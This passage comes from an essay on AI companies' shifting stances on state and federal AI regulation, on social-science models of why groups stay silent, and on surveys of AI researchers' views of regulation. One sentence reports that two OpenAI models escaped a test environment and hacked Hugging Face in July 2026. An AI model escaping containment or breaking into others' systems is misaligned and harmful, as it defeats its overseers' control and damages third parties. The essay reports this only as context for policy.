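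Altman asked for federal rules in 2023 and Kwon did the same in 2024, so opposing SB 1047, a state bill, did not in itself contradict the testimony. The three bills are better evidence of a gap between OpenAI's testimony and its later position. Altman had described a licensing system to Congress, but a year later OpenAI cited bills that placed no duties on developers as examples of progress.

### Letting others object

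A company can praise regulation in its own name while a trade association fights the bill. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Google and Meta, said in 2024 that the federal government was already handling AI safety appropriately. Lovely noted that Republicans had promised to block any meaningful federal law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto the day after OpenAI's letter, saying that government had an important role in regulating AI but that the bill's requirements were "premature".

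An association's position is still poor evidence of what any one member thinks, as Anthropic's membership of TechNet shows.

### Company positions since the veto

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). It also lobbied against California's SB 53 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

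As the industry's campaign for a federal law stalled, OpenAI turned to the states. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. In April 2026 OpenAI backed a state bill that would limit liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. But it also endorsed Illinois's compulsory outside audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that this endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025.

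OpenAI still wanted limits on what states could do. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warned against "policy creep" and said that states should not manage significant national security risks. By September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) was asking Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and encouraging states to act until Congress did. He also endorsed four California bills. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously backed some of them, and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. But he listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it.

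In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards*), while Google and Nvidia were among the companies lobbying Congress to override state rules. According to Shaw (2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*), an industry-funded trip took a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet the companies' executives and lobbyists.

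xAI, which had supported SB 1047, sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act. The federal government joined the case against the law, and a court halted enforcement within weeks, as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts. The Colorado law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, so xAI could consistently support one law and fight the other.

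### Capture, publicity and delay

Critics accuse companies that support regulation of wanting good publicity, rules that hurt their rivals, or a delay while everyone waits for a better law. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is good evidence that they did not design it to burden smaller rivals, though they may have wanted a different law that would. The charge of delay fits OpenAI's position in 2024 better, since the company rejected the bill in favour of federal rules that Congress showed little sign of passing.

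The case for regulatory capture is stronger in 2026. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to protect them better against intruders. OpenAI had already strengthened its own safeguards, at what it called "great cost". Once a company has paid for a safeguard, a law requiring everyone to have it adds little to that company's expenses but raises its competitors'. Darren Kimura, an executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, doubted that all the competitors could absorb the expense.

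But SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the extra duties would have fallen on large rivals, not startups. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and had an obvious reason to look responsible after the hack. A company that had genuinely frightened itself might have made the same request. California could judge the proposal without knowing OpenAI's motive, because a duty to watch for models breaking into other companies' computers is useful whoever asks for it.

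Stan (2026) says in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's shifting positions consistently depend on "who holds the pen". That fits the record fairly well. OpenAI opposed a bill it had not shaped, and later promoted its own blueprint for federal law. But any company with sincere opinions about regulation would also want to influence the drafting.

Support is more convincing when a company backs a strict rule that it did not write, and does so early enough to matter. Some of the four California bills that Lehane endorsed in September 2026 meet the first condition, since OpenAI had previously declined to support them. But all four had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature.

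## How can a group stay silent when many of its members agree?

Founders and researchers deciding whether to back a bill publicly also look at what their colleagues are doing. A manager can single out a lone supporter in an office more easily than one of fifty. If everyone waits for others to speak first, a group may stay silent about something most of its members believe. Social scientists have three main explanations for this: fear of punishment, mistaken beliefs about other people, and a process in which silence leads to more silence.

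### Three explanations of silence

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In spring 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that many Iranians wanted change but hid this wish while the opposition looked weak.

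In Kuran's model, people weigh their reputation against their integrity when choosing what to say publicly. Someone whose private preference is *x* picks the public preference *y* that maximises *R(y)* + *N(y | x)*. *R* is the reward for being known to hold a view, and it grows with the number of people on that side. *N* is the value of being honest, and it is highest when *y* equals *x*. People ignore their effect on who governs, because one voice makes almost no difference. As the opposition grows, so does the reward for joining it, and the people who privately favour it most switch first because they lose the most *N* by lying. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody speaks out even though a fifth of the population wants the most radical change available.

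People in this model can stay silent even if they all know each other's private opinions. Iranians could all have known how unpopular the Shah was and still have waited for others to act. Kuran argued that in practice their silence also misled the government, foreign observers and other dissenters.

He later applied the same explanation to the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe, in *Now out of Never*. It fits both cases well, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight. A government that survives may have millions of secret opponents or hardly any, and after a government falls, many people have a reason to say they always hated it.

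Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. The classic example is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 study of drinking at Princeton. The university's president had just banned beer kegs, and students objected loudly. According to Grown and Flown's *Are College and Drinking as Inextricably Linked as We Think?*, the researchers found that students believed everyone else disliked the ban more than they did themselves. Students didn't need to lie or fear punishment to give each other this false impression. Someone who drinks a beer at a party just to be sociable is not making a false statement, but everyone watching assumes that person is enthusiastic about drinking.

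Later research found a similar misjudgement among more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges, who commonly overestimated how much their peers drank, according to Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*. One of the researchers thought that students based their guesses on the few most visible drinkers. The Society Pages points out that students may understate their own drinking, so the overestimate may be smaller than it appears.

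Correcting the mistake has had mixed results. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, had some new students discuss how they misjudged each other and others discuss how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less. But a publicity campaign based on the same idea failed at another university, as *A Close Look at Why One Social Norms Campaign Did Not Reduce Student Drinking* reports.

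The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that silence spreads because people fear isolation and so constantly estimate which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their view is losing speak less. Others who share it then hear it less often, conclude that it is even weaker than they thought, and fall silent too. To test this, she asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would discuss a controversial subject with the other passengers.

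One survey covered people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Of the 229 who welcomed this, 53 percent would have discussed it on a train, compared with 28 percent of the 388 who thought it dangerous. About 121 supporters and 109 opponents were therefore willing to speak, so a passenger would have heard slightly more from the smaller group.

Noelle-Neumann also found exceptions. On two subjects, minorities of 17 to 25 percent were at least as willing to talk as the majority. She thought a long dispute could reduce a losing side to a "hard core" who no longer cared about being outnumbered.

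Her theory has held up only in part. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), which combined 66 studies of more than 27,000 people, found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. That accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in willingness to speak, although the paper describes the effect as stronger than earlier research had suggested. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues they experienced directly. Colleagues at a small AI company may resemble these groups more than they resemble strangers.

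Few studies have followed people long enough to see a spiral. Matthes did so in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, using three rounds of a survey about unemployment, and his results supported the theory.

It is less clear that people stay silent because they fear isolation. Carroll Glynn and Jack McLeod objected in 1985 that Noelle-Neumann had assumed this without testing it, according to McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory*. In the two studies in *Climate of silence* (2016), people who thought others disagreed with them about climate change kept quiet because they expected to seem less competent, not because they expected to be disliked. A founder who worries that investors will think her naive about technology could easily keep quiet for the same reason.

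The three explanations call for different remedies. A poll showing broad agreement among colleagues won't protect employees who are afraid of their managers, but it might be enough for those who have only misjudged their colleagues. A founder who said nothing about SB 1047 because she thought all her friends hated it may have made the same mistake. In a spiral of silence, it matters who speaks early, because a confident minority can win the argument without persuading anyone.

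### One hundred people and one changed threshold

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter (1978) used this idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* to show that a crowd's behaviour may reveal little about its members. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any choice between two options whose drawbacks depend on how many others have acted. He expected teachers without tenure, for instance, to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than those with tenure.

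Imagine 100 employees who could sign a public letter. One has a threshold of 0 and will sign alone. Another has a threshold of 1 and will sign once one other person has. The remaining thresholds run from 2 to 99, with one employee at each. The first employee signs, then the second, then the third, until all 100 have signed.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first employee still signs, but everyone else needs to see at least two names, so the letter ends with one signature. The two groups are almost identical, and in both, 99 people would sign if enough others did. An outsider would probably conclude that the whole workforce agreed with the letter in the first case, but that only one eccentric employee did in the second.

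Let *F(r)* be the share of people in a group whose threshold is *r* or lower. If a share *r* has signed, the share that will have signed at the next step is *F(r)*. Signing stops when *F(r)* equals *r*, so the average threshold is not enough to predict the result. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. About six people out of 100 acted when the standard deviation, a measure of how much thresholds vary, was just below 12.2, and nearly everyone acted when it was just above 12.2.

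The unanimous result in the first example is fragile. Granovetter calculated that if each group of 100 were a random sample from a large population with the same even spread of thresholds, 37 percent of groups would have nobody willing to go first. Another 14 percent would have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so more than half of the groups would produce one signature or none.

Real people are less rigid than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone with a threshold of 2 might sign after seeing only one name because she is feeling bold, which would close the gap. They also found that, under some conditions, a group acts even though its members have little interest in the outcome.

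The number of people who speak therefore doesn't reliably show how many agree. The fifteen OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter for SB 1047 may have been the supporters with the lowest thresholds. About 120 laboratory employees signed that letter, and more than a thousand signed a different statement in July 2026. That increase could have happened without many of them changing their minds. A long list can also mislead, because the person with a threshold of 99 signs last and may care less about the cause than about being the only one missing.

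### How badly people misjudge each other

For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 to estimate what percentage of the country supported various climate policies. They compared these estimates with national polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

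| Question | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79 and 88 percent of people guessed too low, depending on the question. Supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but Americans believed almost the reverse. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, which fits false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others share your opinion. But Democrats also guessed much too low. Education made hardly any difference, since people with doctorates were off by 27 percentage points and people who had not finished high school by 28.

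The average guesses were well below 50 percent, so the results can't be explained by people with no idea of the answer guessing 50, which would be too low for any popular policy. The figures for actual support are less certain. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* reports that list experiments, which let people answer without revealing their opinion on a particular item, suggest that ordinary polls may miss some scepticism. If so, the real gap is smaller. Sparkman and colleagues measured beliefs, not silence, so their survey doesn't show that anyone kept quiet because of a wrong guess.

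An experiment in Saudi Arabia does show people changing their behaviour. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how the rest of their group had answered, and about three-quarters underestimated the support.

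The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number for their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were not told the number, 23 percent chose the service, compared with 32 percent of those who were. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, which is strong evidence that the correction caused it.

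The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later. About 16 percent of those who had heard the true number said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of those who had not. About 6 percent of the first group said that their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1 percent of the second. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs.

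The men could have been telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and used a list experiment with half of them. Agreement was 80 percent with the list and 82 percent with the direct question, so there was little sign of false answers. In a separate trial, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between working from home and doing the same job outside the home for more pay. Telling the women about the national result raised the share who chose to work outside the home from 18 percent to about 33 percent.

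But only about a third of the men chose the job service even after learning how many others agreed with them, so misjudging their neighbours was evidently not the only obstacle. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimated support for women working, but found quite different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. People can agree with a general statement and still have reservations about what follows from it, just as someone can favour AI regulation but dislike a particular bill.

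Bursztyn and colleagues also found that men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives judged others' opinions fairly accurately, while those who rarely did were far off. Safety researchers who argue about AI risk every day probably know their own team's opinions well, but founders who talk mostly about customers and hiring may know much less about what other founders think of a state bill.

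### From private knowledge to common knowledge

A man in Riyadh could sign his wife up regardless of what the others did, but signing a public letter is safer when many others sign too. Each person's decision therefore depends on what they expect their colleagues to do, which in turn depends on what they think those colleagues know.

*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the standard definition of common knowledge. Two people have it when both know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Pinker, in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, illustrates it with Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes. Everyone in the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked. When a boy shouts it, everyone hears him and knows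 that everyone else has heard him too, so people can laugh without fear of laughing alone.

Suppose 80 of 100 researchers at a laboratory support a bill, and each researcher receives a private email saying so. Each supporter will sign a letter if she expects at least 20 others to sign. She now knows that most of her colleagues agree. But if she thinks only she received the email, she will assume the others still feel outnumbered and will stay quiet, so she stays quiet too. If the head of research announces the number at a staff meeting, each supporter sees that everyone else has heard it and has a much better reason to expect others to sign.

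People can't think through an endless series of "she knows that I know". In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, participants treated an event that everyone had witnessed as enough for common knowledge, though they sometimes overestimated what others knew. *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on group music-making, also notes that people who are nearly certain at each step of the series behave about the same as they would with true common knowledge.

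Common knowledge doesn't remove the risk of punishment. If one investor can ruin every founder who signs a public statement, the founders may all know that they agree and still say nothing. Common knowledge helps most when each person's risk falls as more people speak out.

### How a letter can lower thresholds

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. A short introduction says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is partly meant to "create common knowledge" that more and more experts and prominent people take those risks seriously.

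The statement's broad wording made it easier to sign. A sentence with no definitions, penalties or deadlines gives people few details to object to, and investors can't tell from it which costs a signer would accept. But the broad wording also makes it harder to know what the signers want. Sam Altman signed the statement, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year without contradicting it.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, which made signing safer for their employees because they could do so without contradicting the boss. Prominent people also change what others expect. Kuran's model gives influential people more weight in public opinion for this reason. In his example, a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more weight than a peasant in a remote region.

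People pay attention to those they know as well as to the famous. Granovetter imagined a man who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. Only 48 have, but he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and he gives his friends twice the weight of strangers. By his count, 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, have joined, so he joins too. Similarly, a young academic may find the signature of a colleague in the next office more reassuring than Geoffrey Hinton's.

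Organisers can also collect names privately and release them all at once, as the Center for AI Safety did with its first prominent signers, so that nobody has to be seen going first. They can even promise to publish nothing until they have a certain number of names. Suppose they promise to wait for 50 signatures in the group of 100 where one changed threshold left a single signature. Every signer then knows that at least 49 others will appear with them. Exactly 50 people have thresholds of 49 or lower, so all 50 can safely sign. Once their names are public, the person with a threshold of 50 joins, then the person with 51, and so on until all 100 have signed, without anybody changing their opinion. People do have to trust the organisers to keep an unfinished list secret.

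Anonymity reduces the risk to each signer more directly, and anonymous signatures still add to the total that others see. But readers have to trust the organisers' checks on signers. A hesitant employee also cannot find out whether anyone she respects has signed, as she could with the 2023 statement, which relied on names.

Several of those signers were founders, including Simon Last of Notion and two co-founders of xAI. Founders were evidently willing to express concern about AI publicly when the wording was general and respected people were signing too. The signers had not necessarily been hiding their concern before. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, for example, had been warning about advanced AI for years. The statement gathered opinions that some people had already expressed separately, and may have encouraged others to express theirs for the first time.

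### When there may be no hidden agreement

None of these models can show that a silent group secretly agrees. Granovetter wrote that he started from people's preferences and didn't try to explain them. If only one person in a group of 100 has signed, the other 99 may be waiting for more people to sign, or they may just as well be people who would never sign. In Kuran's model, the public may also be content with things as they are. In one of his examples, so few people want change that no news about the opposition's strength could start a revolution.

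If people stay silent after a poll shows wide agreement, they may still fear punishment, may not care enough to act, or may have agreed only with a vague question. If an anonymous, well-designed poll finds little agreement, the silence needs no special explanation.

The people who speak up can be wrong about their numbers too. In 1971 West Germans were about evenly split on recognising East Germany when Noelle-Neumann's institute asked them whether most of their compatriots favoured it. Among supporters, 49 percent thought most people agreed with them and 19 percent thought most disagreed, while among opponents the figures were 57 and 8 percent. Founders who signed against SB 1047 may have overestimated how many other founders agreed with them, especially if they heard about the bill mainly from people who opposed it. The bill's supporters, who met one another at Wiener's dinners, could have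 made the same mistake.

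## How many AI researchers and tech workers favour regulation when surveyed?

People who keep quiet about a bill at work may still give their opinion of it in an anonymous survey. However, nobody appears to have published a survey that asked a representative sample of frontier laboratory staff or startup founders about regulation. Pollsters have instead surveyed tech workers in general, and AI researchers, who mostly work at universities.

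### Surveys of laboratory staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. It covers the concerns employees might raise, how companies evaluate them, which channels exist for raising them and what stops people from speaking up. Regulation isn't among the listed topics. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published one.

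The survey's design shows that it is hard to protect respondents while keeping out impostors. AIWI recruits people in ways that give it some idea of who is answering, includes questions that only insiders should find easy, and removes answers that contradict each other. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch fakes. It may monitor only data that can't identify anyone, but a nervous employee could reasonably quit the survey after reading both statements.

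Even a large response would not be representative, because employees choose whether to take part. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and against federal preemption of state AI laws, so people who share its worries are more likely to hear about the survey and finish it. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* mentions other anonymous surveys, in which AI employees said they feared retaliation. However, employees who are afraid to report a danger may have no opinion on a bill.

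For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts at laboratories, universities and civil society groups to take a survey, and 51 replied. Nearly all agreed that laboratories should assess a model's risks before release and let outsiders audit it. On average, laboratory staff agreed more with the proposed practices than the other experts did, which counts against the idea that they think safety requirements are pointless. But Schuett and colleagues chose leading experts rather than ordinary engineers, and asked what laboratories should do, not what the law should require.

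### Tech workers and SB 1047

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, polled 1,000 Californian voters online on 9 July 2024. Of those who worked in tech, 64 percent supported SB 1047 and 17 percent opposed it, compared with 58 and 20 percent of everyone else, according to AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. This appears to support Wiener's claim that tech workers liked the bill more than the general public did. Lovely also wrote that the bill had "even stronger support from tech workers".

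AIPI's published tables, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, don't give the number of tech workers, but it can be estimated because the overall result is an average of the results for tech workers and for everyone else, weighted by the size of each group. Support for creating a Frontier Model Division, for example, was 71 percent among tech workers, 51 percent among everyone else and 53 percent overall, so tech workers must have been about a tenth of the sample. Allowing for rounding, the results for all the questions together imply a share of between 8 and 14 percent, or roughly 80 to 140 people.

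If the poll included 110 tech workers, a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The actual margin was wider because AIPI weighted the answers to make its sample resemble the electorate. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey*, a copy of the main results, gives a margin of 5.2 points for the whole poll, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. Increasing the tech workers' margin in the same proportion gives about 15 points, so their true support could have been anywhere from 49 to 79 percent.

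The six-point difference between tech workers and other voters has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is little evidence that tech workers liked the bill more. Among tech workers, support exceeded opposition by 47 points, with a margin of error of about 24, so unless the web panel was badly unrepresentative, more of them favoured the bill than opposed it.

The poll provides almost no evidence about the views of laboratory employees. California has about 22 million registered voters, so even if 20,000 of them worked at frontier laboratories, a poll of 1,000 voters would include about one such employee.

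Tech workers' answers also varied a lot between similar questions.

| Position | Tech workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Support SB 1047 | 64% | 58% |
| Governor Newsom should sign it | 64% | 50% |
| Their state legislators should vote for it | 46% | 47% |
| Create a Frontier Model Division | 71% | 51% |
| Make companies test large models for catastrophic harm | 60% | 68% |

It is hard to see why someone would want the governor to sign a bill but not want legislators to pass it. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had only just heard of SB 1047 and had no firm opinion. Thirty-six percent of tech workers were unsure on the question about legislators, compared with 21 percent on the question about Newsom.

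AIPI's press release also mixed up some of the results. It reported that 70 percent of tech workers supported compulsory testing, but in the full tables that figure is their support for an emergency shutdown requirement. The tables show that 60 percent supported testing and 23 percent opposed it, while 9 percent of everyone else were opposed. The press release understated tech workers' support for liability for catastrophic harm, giving it as 60 percent when it was 73 percent.

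AIPI says its core mission is to demonstrate that the public has "valid concerns about the future of AI" and wants regulation, so it has a stake in what its polls find. Its July question gave both sides' arguments, but it described the bill's opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which made the opponents sound rather shrill.

After criticism of its earlier polls on the bill, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher sceptical of AI regulation. Their question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also gave a better argument against the bill, that harming open-source AI could concentrate power in a few companies. In mid-September, 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The July wording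 had therefore not created the majority. But AIPI's summary of the joint poll gives no separate results for tech workers, so the 64 percent figure for them still depends on the July poll.

The wording affected results more when pollsters asked who should make the rules. In July, 57 percent of AIPI's respondents wanted California to lead on regulating AI, and 16 percent wanted it to avoid harsh regulations. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, while 34 percent thought only the federal government should act. When Bold Decision (2024), a polling firm, asked 1,005 likely voters in August where policies for safe AI would be best addressed, 51 percent chose the federal level and 25 percent chose the state level.

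These results are compatible. If 62 percent supported SB 1047 and 51 percent preferred federal policy, at least 13 percent must have held both views. A tech worker in that group could honestly support the bill in a poll and tell a colleague that Congress should handle AI.

### What AI researchers think

Three large surveys questioned AI researchers in 2024.

| Survey | People invited | Answers analysed | Question | Result |
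|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 7,933 authors and speakers at conferences, living in the United States | 1,013 | Is the greater worry too little government regulation of AI or too much? | 56% said too little |
| University College London | 99,516 authors of AI papers worldwide | 4,260 | Should the people who create AI systems be held responsible for their real-world impacts? | About two-thirds agreed |
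| Study of subjective experience in AI | 10,550 authors at leading AI conferences and a journal | 582 | Should governments immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience? | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |

Pew's question is the closest to a general question about regulation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of experts and about six in ten members of the public said regulation won't go far enough. The question doesn't name a law, and the answer depends partly on what regulation people expect. An expert who wants only one modest disclosure rule but expects Congress to pass nothing could truthfully give this answer, as could one who wants a licensing agency.

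Some 53 percent of the experts also told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Distrust of companies was much higher among experts at universities (60 percent) than among those at private companies (39 percent). Company experts may see more of the careful work companies do, or they may be more loyal to their employers.

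The University College London survey has little about law. "Held responsible" could mean paying damages in court, but it could also mean facing public criticism or feeling guilty. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, reports that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI.

The answers about training data are more useful, because they concern an actual restriction on companies. Only one in four researchers thought that companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. In industry, 43 percent wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission first, compared with 47 percent in universities, according to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Many industry researchers were therefore willing, in a survey, to support a rule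 that would be expensive for companies like their own. But someone can easily want strict rules on copyright without wanting any on catastrophic risk.

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

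O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers for the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, which they treat as a corrective to the attention that safety campaigners give it. But researchers who named something else may also worry about existential risk. Answers about control of AI, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment were also counted separately, and adding them to existential risk brings the total to as much as 12 percent. The most common worry, at 11 percent, was deliberate misuse, which was also one of SB 1047's main concerns.

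In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), AI researchers split evenly on whether to immediately regulate AI that can feel or perceive, for example by experiencing pain. The typical researcher put the chance that any such system already existed at 1 percent, so a researcher could oppose immediate regulation simply because they thought there was nothing to regulate yet. Among the public, 66 percent supported immediate regulation, although they too thought such systems unlikely to exist.

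Other answers in the same study suggest that timing mattered a lot. Some 78 percent of researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, and 68 percent thought developers should start putting safeguards in place now, but 66 percent opposed a ban. Many evidently wanted companies to take precautions now and thought the law could wait, much like the opponents of SB 1047 who called its standards premature. Each person answered a random half of the governance questions, so the margin of error is about six points, and the 41–40 split is too close to show which view was more common.

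### Who answered

Non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, could be large in all three surveys. About 13 percent of the experts Pew invited took part. Dreksler and colleagues got answers from 6.2 percent of the people who received their invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that matches the number who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were 4.3 percent of those invited.

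Pew's low response rate could account for the majority it found. Suppose that 56 percent of the 13 percent who answered worried more about too little regulation, but only 45 percent of the other 87 percent did. The figure for everyone Pew invited would then be 46 percent, short of a majority. Nobody knows whether the people who ignored Pew's emails were less worried than those who replied, and they could equally have been more worried.

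The three teams recruited people differently. After a trial run drew very few responses, the Pew Research Center rewrote its invitation to stress the topic's importance and offered a $25 gift card, according to its description of its methods. This probably attracted people with stronger opinions about AI's place in society. Pew's list also included speakers at conferences on AI ethics and government policy, who may favour regulation more than most engineers do. Dreksler and colleagues paid the equivalent of $50 and told people only that the survey was about AI, so their respondents were less likely to have taken part because of the subject. Their result was also more evenly divided, but the surveys' questions differ too much to attribute this to the invitations.

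Any of these three surveys could have included employees of AI laboratories, but none reports their answers separately. In the University College London sample, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23 percent included government staff. Dreksler and colleagues recommend that future studies look specifically at researchers developing frontier systems.

### Earlier and later surveys

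In 2021, before SB 1047 was proposed, Baobao Zhang and co-authors including Dreksler, Horowitz and Dafoe published a survey of 524 people who had presented work at two leading AI conferences. A strong majority wanted safety research given higher priority and wanted institutions to review papers for possible harms before publication. Both were changes within the research community that required no new laws.

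Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2024 in *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*. The respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In the group's 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Fortune (2026).

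O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. The complaint is reasonable, and the answers are also poor evidence of researchers' views on regulation, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of disaster could support a strict law, think no law would help, or fear that regulation would let a more reckless country take the lead.

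Researchers' opinions may have changed since the 2024 surveys. Tech Brew pointed out that the University College London survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

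The shift since 2024 looks large, but the two surveys' figures don't measure the same thing. In 2024, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, which a person can do without wanting to slow down. The 2026 result is still striking because slowing or stopping frontier development goes further than anything in SB 1047. It doesn't show how many researchers would vote for a law requiring this, since some may want the laboratories to agree on a slowdown themselves or governments to negotiate one.

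Other recent polls could be mistaken for evidence about AI researchers but surveyed different people. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5 percent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. These experts were predicting what would happen, not saying what they wanted.

Polls of the general public on AI regulation give results that depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey in which 41 percent of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27 percent thought it would go too far. An AI laboratory employee who supports safety standards therefore agrees with most of the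 country.

### Impressions from inside

With no survey of laboratory staff, people rely on what insiders tell them. The researcher who told Lovely that safety colleagues broadly supported SB 1047 did not say how many had given an opinion. If the researcher had talked to ten colleagues and eight liked the bill, the 95 percent confidence interval for support among a large safety staff would be 44 to 97 percent, even if those ten were a random sample. In practice, the estimate would be less reliable than that, because people discuss politics with colleagues they get on with.

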